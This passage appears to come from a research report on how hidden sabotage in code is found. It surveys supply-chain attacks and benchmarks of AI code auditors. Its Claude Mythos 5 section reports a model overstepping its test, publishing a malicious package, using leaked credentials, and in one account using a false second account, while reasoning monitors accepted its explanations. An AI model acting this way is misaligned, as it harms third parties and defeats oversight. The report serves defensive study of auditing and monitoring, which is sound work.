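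Heintel (2022) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* that none of the judges found the trick until they read the entrant's explanation. They found seven other, far less serious weaknesses, which may have distracted them from the trick. The judge who commented on the entry was sure that a good unit test or a fuzzer (a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) would have exposed it. This supports testing behaviour over reading code, although the judge does not describe running such a test.

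### What the contests can't measure

The Underhanded C Contest published mainly its winners and runners-up, so readers see mostly its best submissions. About a third of the 2015 submissions used the same trick, and Craver left most of those off his short list because the code looked careless or the trigger was unrealistic. Other contests published more. Horn published every Obfuscated V entry he scored, and the Solidity contests of 2020 and 2022 released every qualifying submission. But the organisers don't report how many flaws the judges found before reading the explanations, so readers can't calculate a catch rate. They can't calculate a false-alarm rate either, because the entries included no harmless programs and the judges knew that every entry was supposed to contain a flaw.

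Knowing that the entries contained tricks should have made the judges more alert than ordinary reviewers, just as being told to look for security problems helped participants in Braz and colleagues' experiment. If experts can't find a trick they know is there, a busy reviewer who doesn't suspect one has little chance. But that reviewer might also miss tricks that the judges found, so entries that failed in the contest are not necessarily harmless in practice.

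Contest entrants also have more freedom than most saboteurs, because they write the whole program and can shape all of it around the flaw. Åkesson, for example, designed the steps before the faulty comparison so that the misread numbers would still give usable results. An agent fixing the shop's export has to fit any sabotage into existing code and into a change that somebody asked for. But it can hide a flaw among far more code than a 66-line contest entry contains.

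Most of the entries are in C, which Craver chose because it gives programmers so many ways to go wrong. Several of the tricks Wheeler examined depend on C's macros or its loose control of memory, which many newer languages lack. But the Solidity winners show that these newer languages have pitfalls of their own. In *Hack-a-Vote*, Price, Rudys and colleagues (2004) describe a demonstration voting machine they built in Java. It had about 2,000 lines of code, some 30 times as many as Åkesson's entry, and they report that bugs were easy to introduce and difficult to detect in an audit.

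## Where the harmful code lay in known supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something a program's makers rely on, or with the way the program reaches its users. The attacker may not have to fool anyone who reads the program, whereas contest judges read the code that contains the trick. Eight known cases from 2003 to 2026 differ in where the harmful code lay, whether a reviewer of the main program could have seen it, and what exposed it. The main program is the one the attacker wanted to reach, such as a bitcoin wallet that used a tampered library.

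### A tampered copy of Linux

In 2003, the developers of Linux kept its kernel, the core of the operating system, in BitKeeper, a version-control system. They also offered a public copy in an older version-control system for people who preferred it. That November, somebody broke into the server that held the copy and added two lines to a function. The lines looked like a routine check for bad input, but they used a single equals sign, which sets a value in C, where a comparison needs two. Anyone who called the function in a particular way would have gained full control of the computer.

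No reviewer had seen the change, because it never went through BitKeeper. A routine comparison with the original revealed it within about a day. Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, reported it on the developers' mailing list. When he posted the two lines, other developers soon recognised a backdoor. Their task was far easier than ordinary review because they had only two lines to read and already knew that nobody could account for them.

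### A dependency's dependency

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a small JavaScript library that programmers were downloading nearly two million times a week from npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. He no longer used it, and in 2018 he handed it to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. In September the new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. In October a new version of flatmap-stream contained code to steal from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet.

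Copay's own code contained none of the harmful code. Someone who read event-stream would have seen only a new dependency. Even flatmap-stream's public source was clean. The harmful code was only in the package on npm, in a compressed form that people can hardly read, and much of it was encrypted so that it would decrypt only inside Copay.

The code was discovered because it used an outdated decryption function, which produced a warning for programmers using an unrelated tool that also depended on event-stream. In November one of them, Ayrton Sparling, traced the warning to flatmap-stream and reported it.

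### A build that swapped a file

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Attackers got into the system that builds it, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. When a build started, their malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result as it signed every release, and from March 2020 customers received it as an ordinary update.

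SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that the backdoor was not in its source code repository, so its reviewers could have read all the code there without finding it. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers carried out further attacks on only a small share of them, which US officials later put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

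Staff at one of those companies, the security firm FireEye, noticed that somebody had registered a second phone for an employee's logins. When they asked, the employee knew nothing about it. In December 2020, their investigation led back to the Orion update. If the build had been reproducible, repeating it on a clean machine could have revealed the swapped file much earlier.

### The xz backdoor

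xz Utils is a set of compression tools whose library comes with most versions of Linux. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the account that took over much of his work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | An account named Jia Tan sends its first small improvement to the project |
| April–June 2022 | Other accounts complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control |
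| December 2022 | Jia Tan starts to add changes directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds test files that contain disguised harmful code |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, with a script that activates the code |
| 9 March 2024 | Version 5.6.1 follows |
| 28–29 March 2024 | Andres Freund warns Linux distributors privately, then publishes his findings |

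The target was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to most Linux servers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but some Linux distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which manages a machine's services, and systemd's library used xz. An auditor could therefore have read all of OpenSSH without seeing the harmful code in xz.

Reviewers of xz had a slightly better chance. The test files were in the public source, but compressed data looks random, and a compression tool needs compressed test files. The activating script was only in the release files. Someone who compared the release files with the source would have found it. But release files often contain generated scripts that the source doesn't, so a difference was not suspicious in itself.

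Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while measuring its speed on a test edition of Debian Linux. Logins were using too much processor time and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd errors involving the same library in earlier tests. He stressed in his public message that he was not a security researcher. The affected versions had reached the test editions of several distributions but almost no stable ones, so he probably prevented a far larger incident.

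### A label that pointed to different code

Many GitHub projects have workflows, scripts that run automatically, for instance to test each pull request. Workflows often hold credentials, such as passwords and access keys for other systems. They can also call shared scripts, known as actions, that other people maintain. More than 23,000 repositories used one such action, tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a change touches.

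In March 2025 an attacker added code to this action that printed a project's credentials in its workflow logs, which anyone can read if the project is public. The attacker also moved the action's version labels, including old ones, to point to the new code. A project that had used the same version safely for a year would now run the attacker's code, even though its own files had not changed.

Of the eight cases, this is the most like the edit to `remove_private_fields` for the web shop's newsletter. In both, the name and the call stayed the same while the code behind them changed. Somebody at the shop could see the edit in a pull request, but the 23,000 projects had no pull request because the change happened in someone else's repository. The security company StepSecurity noticed within a day, when its monitoring tool detected workflows contacting an unexpected internet address.

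### Three hours of Axios

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with tens of millions of downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, attackers who had taken over its main maintainer's account published two new versions on npm. These added a dependency that the library never used. Installing the dependency ran a program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. The project's public source didn't contain the change. Security firms' automatic scanners flagged the packages quickly, and npm removed them after about three hours.

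Three hours can be long enough for a malicious release to be installed. A 2026 report by the monitoring company Datadog, cited in the security newsletter tl;dr sec, found that half of organisations install at least one dependency within a day of its release. Many do so without deciding to, because npm projects commonly accept any future version of a package that is similar enough to the current one.

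OpenAI was among the affected users. The incident put at risk the certificate it used to sign its Mac applications, which an attacker could have used to make other software look like OpenAI's. The company found no evidence that existing installations had been compromised, but it replaced the certificate. It traced its exposure to a misconfigured GitHub workflow, so the dependency ran in an automation script rather than in a product that customers used.

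Another npm attack, through packages from the TanStack project, affected two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers stole a limited number of credentials from the company's code repositories. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reported that attackers had downloaded its codebase in the same incident. The attackers did not need to target either company specifically, because both used the same packages as thousands of others.

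### The reviewer at Todoist

The attack on Todoist, a to-do list app with more than 50 million users, is the only case where a reviewer is known to have examined the harmful changes. According to *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d’utilisateurs* (Lazzaroni, 2026), the attack began at 14:04 UTC on 22 November 2026, when somebody first used a stolen credential for the company's version-control system. The attacker changed workflows in three repositories to extract more credentials, and by the next morning had used one of them to take over an employee's account and reach the live databases.

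The attacker downloaded email addresses and scrambled passwords for about 6 per cent of Todoist's users. Todoist reported finding "no changes to application code", as quoted in SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026). An auditor could have read all of the app's code afterwards without finding a trace of the attack.

But the changes to the workflows went through pull requests (PRs), and Todoist's AI reviewer looked at them. The company's chief executive, Amir Salihefendić, wrote on X that the reviewer treated them "like completely normal PRs" (Faisal, 2026, *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*). He thought a junior developer would have raised the alarm. He described the reviewer's models as some of the best available and blamed its instructions instead, saying they gave it too little guidance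 to look for data theft. The company added a check for data theft on 24 November, the day after it discovered the attack.

His explanation fits Braz and colleagues' experiment, in which far more people noticed a leak of private data when instructed to look for security problems. That result also casts doubt on his remark about junior developers. Code that sends credentials to a stranger may well be easier to spot than the leak in that experiment, but nobody has tested these pull requests on junior developers who didn't know to expect an attack.

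Salihefendić later added that the reviewer wasn't the root of the problem, since the requests came from a trusted developer's account. The company suspects that someone compromised an employee's device but hasn't confirmed it. A familiar name can reassure a reviewer much as a sensible function name can, but it is no better as evidence when someone else is using the account.

Todoist had put a good deal of work into its reviewer, which Prasad (2026) described in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* less than three weeks before the attack. The company built it because the number of pull requests was growing by a double-digit percentage each month and engineers couldn't keep up. It was meant to complement human review and handled about 4,500 reviews a month. In one of Prasad's examples, an early version found the same function in two files and suggested sharing it, but a reviewer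 that can improve modules in this way can evidently still miss a theft.

Monitoring detected the breach at 17:01 UTC on 23 November, almost 27 hours after it began, by flagging an administrator account that nobody at the company expected. A similar attack took place that month at 1Password (2026), which makes a password manager. An attacker used an employee's GitHub account to push harmful code to the company's own backend services, and the code downloaded customers' names and email addresses.

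### A package written by Claude

The author in the last case was an AI model. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the test had misconfigured it and left the model online.

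Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. According to Willison (2026), the company routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and this check gave the model its way in. Other firms' automatic scanners got the package removed about an hour after it appeared.

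The scanners found the package but not the reason for it. Anthropic learned that its own model was responsible when it searched about 141,000 records of earlier tests. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't. New monitors that Anthropic later tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's explanation. A code reviewer can make the same mistake by believing a comment without checking the code beneath it.

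Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions, and the model was trying to complete its task rather than harm users. The case shows that a model can publish a working malicious package, but it is weak evidence about how a model would hide one. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes more deceptive behaviour, in which the model used a false second account when somebody challenged its work.

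### Layers and discoveries

| Case | Where the harmful code lay | Could a reviewer of the main program have seen it? | What exposed it | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | A public copy of the source | No | Automatic comparison with the original | About a day |
| event-stream, 2018 | A dependency's dependency | No | A programmer tracing a warning | Over 6 weeks |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build process | No | Staff asking about an unfamiliar phone | Over 8 months |
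| xz Utils, 2024 | Release files and test files of a dependency | No | An engineer looking into slow logins | Nearly 5 weeks |
| tj-actions, 2025 | A shared automation script | No | Automatic network monitoring | Under a day |
| Axios, 2026 | A dependency's dependency | No | Automatic package scanners | Under 3 hours |
| Todoist, 2026 | The company's own automation scripts | Yes | Automatic alert about a new account | 27 hours |
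| Claude's package, 2026 | A package in a public store | No | Automatic package scanners | About an hour |

In seven of the eight cases, a reviewer who carefully read every proposed change to the main program could not have seen the harmful code. In the eighth, Todoist, the reviewer could have seen it only if the workflows count as part of the program. Nobody discovered any of the attacks by reading a proposed change. Automatic checks exposed five, and people who looked into something odd exposed the other three.

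In these cases, reading code worked much better for explaining a known oddity than for noticing one. The Linux developers understood the two lines as soon as they saw them. Sparling read code to find the cause of a warning, and Freund did so to find the cause of a delay.

The automatic checks were also much faster, taking 27 hours at most, while the three discoveries by people took between five weeks and eight months. But automatic checks might not have caught those three attacks sooner, because the attackers behind event-stream, SolarWinds and xz wrote code that showed little activity on most machines. The tj-actions and Axios attackers stole whatever they could from everyone at once, which is easier for a tool to detect.

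### Reach and hiding

Reuse can help an attacker in two ways. It can give a harmful change reach, so that one edit affects many programs or organisations, and it can hide the change from people who could have objected, because they use the code without reading it. A shared component can provide either without the other. If a hundred features call a helper and every programmer at the company reads each edit to it, a harmful edit has a lot of reach but is poorly hidden. A harmful line in a dull module that nothing else uses is well hidden but has little reach.

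Reuse helped attackers reach more systems in six of the eight cases. In the SolarWinds case, this was because thousands of organisations ran the same product, not because of how its code was divided. Claude's package reached the fewest systems, only 15, because nobody had relied on it before. Reuse didn't help the attackers in the other two cases, Linux and Todoist, where they broke into a server or an account and changed what they found there.

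Reuse also helped to hide the code in the event-stream, xz, tj-actions and Axios attacks. Each time, the harmful code arrived under a name that people already trusted, from a repository or store that they didn't review. The SolarWinds attackers hid their code just as well without reuse, by adding it to Orion during the build, so that it was in the finished program but not in the source repository. Orion would have been just as vulnerable if it had been a single file with no modules or dependencies.

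These counts support part of the case against abstraction, that it is risky when strangers control the code behind a name and can replace it without the user's approval. But none of the eight attacks relied on a module or shared helper inside the main program. An edit to `remove_private_fields` at least appears in a pull request, and the web shop's own staff decide whether to accept it. The attacks are therefore weak evidence that dividing a program into modules makes it easier to hide a backdoor in them.

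Copying the shared code into each program would have given some protection, because a copy doesn't change when the original does, but it would also have kept out later security fixes. Projects can get the same protection without copying by pinning each dependency or action to an exact version and updating it deliberately. Several package tools now also support what tl;dr sec calls cooldowns, which make a project wait before it accepts a new release. A week's wait would have kept out the Axios versions and Claude's package, because scanners had caught them by then. It would not have been long enough for event-stream, SolarWinds or xz.

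Wide distribution can also expose harmful code. The event-stream code targeted one wallet, but it ran on so many other people's machines that someone noticed a warning. Freund found the xz backdoor because the library was on a machine he was using for something else. The SolarWinds attackers limited this risk by leaving most of their 18,000 potential victims alone, and their backdoor lasted the longest. An attacker with one target may prefer a component that only the target uses, because fewer other people could notice the code.

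### Why the known cases are a biased sample

People know about these attacks because something exposed them, so the sample leaves out those that nobody has noticed. This matters for the count of layers if some layers are easier to watch than others. Let *N*ᵢ be the true number of attacks in layer *i*, and *e*ᵢ the chance that an attack there becomes known. The layer's expected share of the known cases is then roughly

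*N*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / (*N*₁*e*₁ + *N*₂*e*₂ + …)

Dependencies may make up a larger share of known attacks than of all attacks, because thousands of people run a popular npm package while only a few employees may ever see a company's private code. Suppose there have been 100 attacks through dependencies and 100 through companies' own reviewed code, and that scanners and outsiders expose 80 of the first kind while only 10 of the second ever come to light. Dependencies would then account for 89 per cent of known attacks but only half of all attacks. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

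A backdoor in reviewed source can also look like a mistake, and whoever finds it will then usually fix it and record an ordinary vulnerability. Some deliberate flaws in reviewed code may therefore already be on public lists of accidental ones. A strange package that sends credentials to an unknown address is much harder to mistake for an accident.

The choice of cases also favours attacks through dependencies. A supply-chain attack is an attack through something that others supply, so many of them naturally involve dependencies. An employee who puts a backdoor in their own company's program falls outside this definition, and companies rarely publish such incidents unless customers lose data. The eight cases are well-known or recent ones, not a random sample.

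A list of successful attacks also leaves out almost all of the reviewers' successes, because rejecting a harmful pull request usually means there is no breach and no report. Such attempts may be very common. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* describes a campaign in November 2026 in which attackers used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. No reviewer exposed any of the eight attacks, but that is weak evidence about how many others reviewers stopped.

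Even a deliberate search can miss cases. Anthropic's first search of its test records found three incidents but left out a set of records in which models also had internet access. The company found the fourth only when it assembled material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That makes its count much more credible than a list of attacks that somebody happened to notice. Anthropic could do this because it had kept records of what its models did, whereas a company that wants to count the backdoors in its own code has no comparable record of what its human programmers intended.

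## How well AI reviewers find planted flaws

Nobody can count the backdoors in companies' real code, but researchers who plant flaws know how many a reviewer should find. A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejected every change would catch every flaw. False alarms matter even more when harmless code also looks odd. *CyberDual* (2026) set AI attackers against AI code reviewers, but it covered only memory errors in C and C++ programs and did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes.

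### Nine research projects

Auditing Sabotage Bench, published in April 2026, tests whether auditors can spot sabotage in AI research. Many people hope AI systems will do much of the research on AI safety. A misaligned model doing that research could write code that leads a study to the wrong conclusion.

The benchmark uses nine existing machine-learning projects, each with a paper and its code. For each project, the researchers prepared an honest version, which confirms one of the paper's main results, and one or two sabotaged versions, which lead to a different result. The paper describes the method honestly, but the code may depart from it.

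One project is about subliminal learning. A model told to like owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to like owls too. The sabotaged version uses four other animals and 1,000 training examples instead of 10,000, and the effect disappears. A researcher could make either choice honestly, so this sabotage is harder to judge than a missing staff check in the web shop.

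An auditor receives a paper and a codebase that has a 50 per cent chance of having been sabotaged. The auditor estimates the probability of sabotage and proposes five fixes, with the most promising first.

The researchers summarise the first answer with a measure called AUROC. Let *s* be the auditor's estimate for a randomly chosen sabotaged version and *h* the estimate for a randomly chosen honest one. Then

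AUROC = P(*s* > *h*) + ½ P(*s* = *h*)

AUROC is the chance that the auditor ranks a randomly chosen sabotaged version above a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose an auditor estimates the chance of sabotage at 90, 70 and 40 per cent for three sabotaged versions, and at 60, 50 and 20 per cent for three honest ones. The sabotaged version has the higher estimate in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. The best auditor in the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about the same.

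| Auditor | AUROC | Right fix listed first | Right fix among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People assisted by AI | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

Both could run experiments as well as read the code. The people had 15 minutes for the paper and an hour and 45 minutes for the code, and they received an audit by GPT-5.2. They said two hours was not much and they relied heavily on AI models to understand the code. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how people would do without AI help or with a week to work. With only nine projects, the small differences in the last two columns may be due to chance.

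### Oddities in honest code

Auditors often found something suspicious easily but couldn't tell whether it was sabotage, because real research code also contains bugs and questionable decisions made in good faith. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors mostly overestimated the probability of sabotage, with most of their estimates above 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to accept oddities as reasonable, and most of its estimates were below 50 per cent even when it proposed a correct fix.

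Being too suspicious of all code doesn't lower an auditor's AUROC, because adding 20 points to every estimate leaves their order unchanged. The higher estimates would still matter to an owner deciding which code to investigate. But inconsistency between auditors lowers the score. Suppose one auditor gives an honest version 60 per cent and a sabotaged one 70, while another gives 20 and 40. Each ranks their own pair correctly, but when the estimates are pooled, the first auditor's honest version ranks above the second's sabotaged one. The researchers think disagreements of this kind lowered the human score.

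Auditors were better at finding errors in the code or mathematics than poor choices of data, settings or instructions. When the sabotage was an error in the code or mathematics, Gemini 3.1 Pro's five fixes almost always included the right one. For four sabotages that involved poor choices, every auditor's five fixes included the right one less than 20 per cent of the time. The researchers think omissions are the hardest to find, which agrees with Dunsmore's results for missing code. In the web shop, an AI auditor might therefore be good at finding a reversed condition in the staff check but poor at judging whether the export should include closed accounts.

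The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write sabotages. The best auditor distinguished these from honest code with an AUROC of 0.80, about as well as it did the human-made ones, but found them easier to fix. It listed the right fix first in 68 per cent of cases and among its five suggestions in 73 per cent. Claude was allowed to try several ideas and keep one that worked. An agent would have less freedom to do this at a company that monitored the agent's experiments, and most of the human saboteur's ideas failed at the first attempt because small changes seldom reversed a finding.

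### Following a value through several functions

Auditing Sabotage Bench did not compare different layouts of the same code, so it can't show whether modules help an AI auditor. Studies of ordinary bugs give some idea of how well models follow behaviour from one part of a program to another.

Suppose the web shop has a function that looks up a customer and returns an empty value if the account is closed. The newsletter feature doesn't check for the empty value, so it crashes on closed accounts. A reader has to consider both pieces of code together to find the bug, because the lookup function may be fine for other callers that do check, and the newsletter code looks fine to anyone who assumes there is always a customer.

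According to Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *RepoAudit*, language models struggle with such bugs because they read a program as a sequence of text, although a value set in one place can affect many others. One of their test projects has about 41,000 lines, 6,196 links between functions that call each other, and about 360,000 links through which one value can affect another. The number of possible routes through a function also doubles with each independent yes-or-no decision added in sequence, so 20 decisions give more than a million routes.

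When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the five functions involved in one real bug of this kind, it flagged almost every value it checked as possibly empty. Their tool, RepoAudit, breaks the task into steps. It starts at a suspicious value and uses the model to trace where that value can go within a single function. It records the result, then moves on to whichever function receives the value next. Finally, it uses the model to check whether the conditions along the whole route can all be true at once, and discards the report if they can't.

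RepoAudit reported 51 bugs in 15 projects, and 40 of them were real. On its own, the same model found one of the 40 when given only the function where each bug took effect, and ten when given all the relevant functions at once. This suggests that a model needs both the code from other functions and help analysing it. However, the comparison favours RepoAudit because it included only bugs that RepoAudit had already found. RepoAudit also follows a value through at most four functions, so it can miss bugs that span more.

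### Knowing what a helper does

RepoAudit did much worse in an independent test. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran it with the newer GPT-5.4 on C and C++ projects with 110 known flaws, and it found two. Two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each found about 60 per cent of the flaws. The agents could decide where to look, whereas RepoAudit followed a fixed procedure.

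Shared helpers caused many of the misses. Fifty of the flaws were memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. RepoAudit looked for a short list of common functions that reserve memory, but large projects often have their own, and it missed leaks involving those. The two agents made this mistake less often, but in a file of more than 17,000 lines, neither recognised a helper that reserved memory, so both missed that the code could finish without releasing it.

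Li and colleagues then told the tools which of each project's functions reserve and release memory. The share of leaks they found rose sharply:

| Tool | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 0% | 48% |
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |

This is good evidence for both sides of the argument about abstraction. The helpers did hide behaviour from the AI reviewers, but a short description of each helper removed most of the problem for the two agents. A project with a few shared helpers also needs far fewer descriptions than one with many clones. But the descriptions in this test were accurate. If the code's author also writes the descriptions, a reviewer who relies on them is trusting the author's claims, as with function names. An auditor could instead have a separate model write them from the code, much as Dunsmore's readers wrote their own.

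Calls between functions can also cause false alarms. In one case, Claude Code reported a memory leak because a function finished without releasing some memory, but the calling code released it later. Li and colleagues classified 5,896 false alarms from AI and older tools. About 15 per cent arose because the tool had not followed the code far enough across functions or files.

Giving a model more code may not help it find flaws. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) showed four small models vulnerable functions, either alone or with the functions they call or are called by. Two models did about as well either way, and two did worse with the extra code. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74 per cent of the functions as vulnerable when it saw them alone, and 54 per cent when it also saw the functions they call. However, every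 function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100 per cent. The extra code may therefore have made the two models less inclined to answer "vulnerable" without making them worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

*PRWeaver* (2026) found that splitting a harmful change across several successive pull requests changed the detection rate by at most five percentage points.

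### Large and scattered codebases

An auditor of a whole program has to decide where to look before judging any function. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on this task, using 500 real vulnerabilities. The researchers told each model what type of weakness to look for, and the model had to name the files that developers later changed to fix it. GPT-5.5 did best, but on average only 31 per cent of the files it named were right, and it found 22 per cent of the files that developers had changed.

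The models' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.60 for the smallest projects to 0.06 for the largest. The models also did better when most of a project's code was in a few large files. This seems to be evidence against dividing code into many modules. It also suggests that the oversized functions agents tend to write may be less of a problem for AI auditors than for people.

This result should be treated with some caution. The models could use only 15 commands per project, such as searching for a word or opening a file, so they ran out sooner when the code was scattered. An auditor allowed more commands could open more files. The researchers also measured how the code was spread over files and folders, but not whether the modules had clear interfaces, so a project with well-chosen modules and one with arbitrary divisions could look the same in their data.

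### Newer models

The published results for Auditing Sabotage Bench cover only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which have successors. The most recent evidence on AI reviewers comes from a test of ordinary mistakes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter checks. The reviewers could read the whole project and run their own tests.

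| Reviewer, at high effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) |

Even the best of these reviewers accepted nearly half of the 55 wrong changes, and Opus 5.5 at low effort accepted 37. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks in 32 of the 55 cases. The two lead authors work for a company that makes a review tool, but they registered their plan for the Opus part in advance and published the data.

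Asking the same model again is unlikely to help much, since none of 20 repeated reviews by Opus 5.5 at high effort changed its verdict. A repeat review adds nothing if the model makes the same decision each time, whereas an extra human reviewer has an independent chance of noticing a flaw.

Opus 5.5 also seemed to remember how Django's developers had solved many of the problems. It accepted 71 per cent of the wrong changes when its reasoning relied on such a memory, and 46 per cent otherwise. Part of the gap may arise because the changes in the first group were harder to judge, but the model may also have accepted changes because they resembled the solution it remembered. It would have no such memories of a company's private code, so it could do better or worse there.

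### Ten thousand pull requests a week

Rejecting 2 of every 35 correct changes would cause many false alarms at a large company. The monitoring company Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes the detector Datadog built to flag malicious ones. Early prototypes wrongly flagged more than 10 per cent of harmless changes. Over six months, the team reduced this to 0.03 per cent, mainly by improving the instructions and examples and adding exceptions for patterns known to be safe.

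Suppose that one of 10,000 pull requests in a week is harmful, the detector catches it, and a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm. The table compares Datadog's two rates with an assumed rate of 5 per cent.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 3 | 1 in 4 | 40 minutes |
| 5% | 500 | 1 in 501 | 84 hours |
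| 10% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 167 hours |

At 5 per cent, two people would have to work full time on the alarms to find one harmful change a week, and they would probably stop taking them seriously. More generally, if *N* pull requests include *h* harmful ones, and the detector has a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

*ch* / (*ch* + *f*(*N* − *h*))

Because *h* is tiny compared with *N*, lowering *f* increases this share far more than raising *c* does. Harmful changes may also be much rarer than one a week. If there were one a year, even the 0.03 per cent rate would produce about 156 false alarms for each real one, though checking three alarms a week is still little work.

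An auditor tested on code with a 50 per cent chance of sabotage doesn't face this problem. Auditors that search harder may also raise more false alarms. GPT-5.5 was the best at finding vulnerable files in Priyanshu and colleagues' test. But when the developers had already fixed the flaw, it correctly reported nothing in only 19 to 28 per cent of cases, depending on its settings. Some of the files it named may have had other, unrecorded flaws.

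The two agents in Li and colleagues' study differed in the same way. On current versions of real C and C++ projects, 74 per cent of Claude Code's warnings were false, compared with 9 per cent of Codex's. However, Codex labelled most of the warnings, including its own, so it could have repeated its mistakes when labelling and made its false-warning rate look too low. The researchers checked 621 labels by hand and agreed with 94 per cent of them.

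Datadog's figures are self-reported, and the company now offers the detector to customers. It reports that the detector caught every malicious change linked to known attacks on npm packages. On a set of several hundred changes, it reports a "balanced accuracy", the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless changes correctly passed, of more than 93.5 per cent. If the false-alarm rate on that set was 0.03 per cent, the catch rate was at least 2 × 93.5 − 99.97, or about 87 per cent. But a few hundred changes are too few to measure a rate of 3 in 10,000, so the false-alarm rate and the balanced accuracy may come from different data.

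The detector looks only for malicious changes, which may give it an advantage over a general reviewer like the one that approved the data theft at Todoist. When Datadog's team ran the detector on the harmful code from the tj-actions attack, it identified the credential theft and the change's misleading description.

The AI reviewer reads the diff along with details such as the author and the type of project. It splits a large diff into pieces and judges each one separately, so it has trouble noticing harm that depends on code elsewhere. In the web shop, it would see the edit to the list of private fields, but not the newsletter feature that the edit affects. Lamb and colleagues plan to explore agents that can look up more of the surrounding code.
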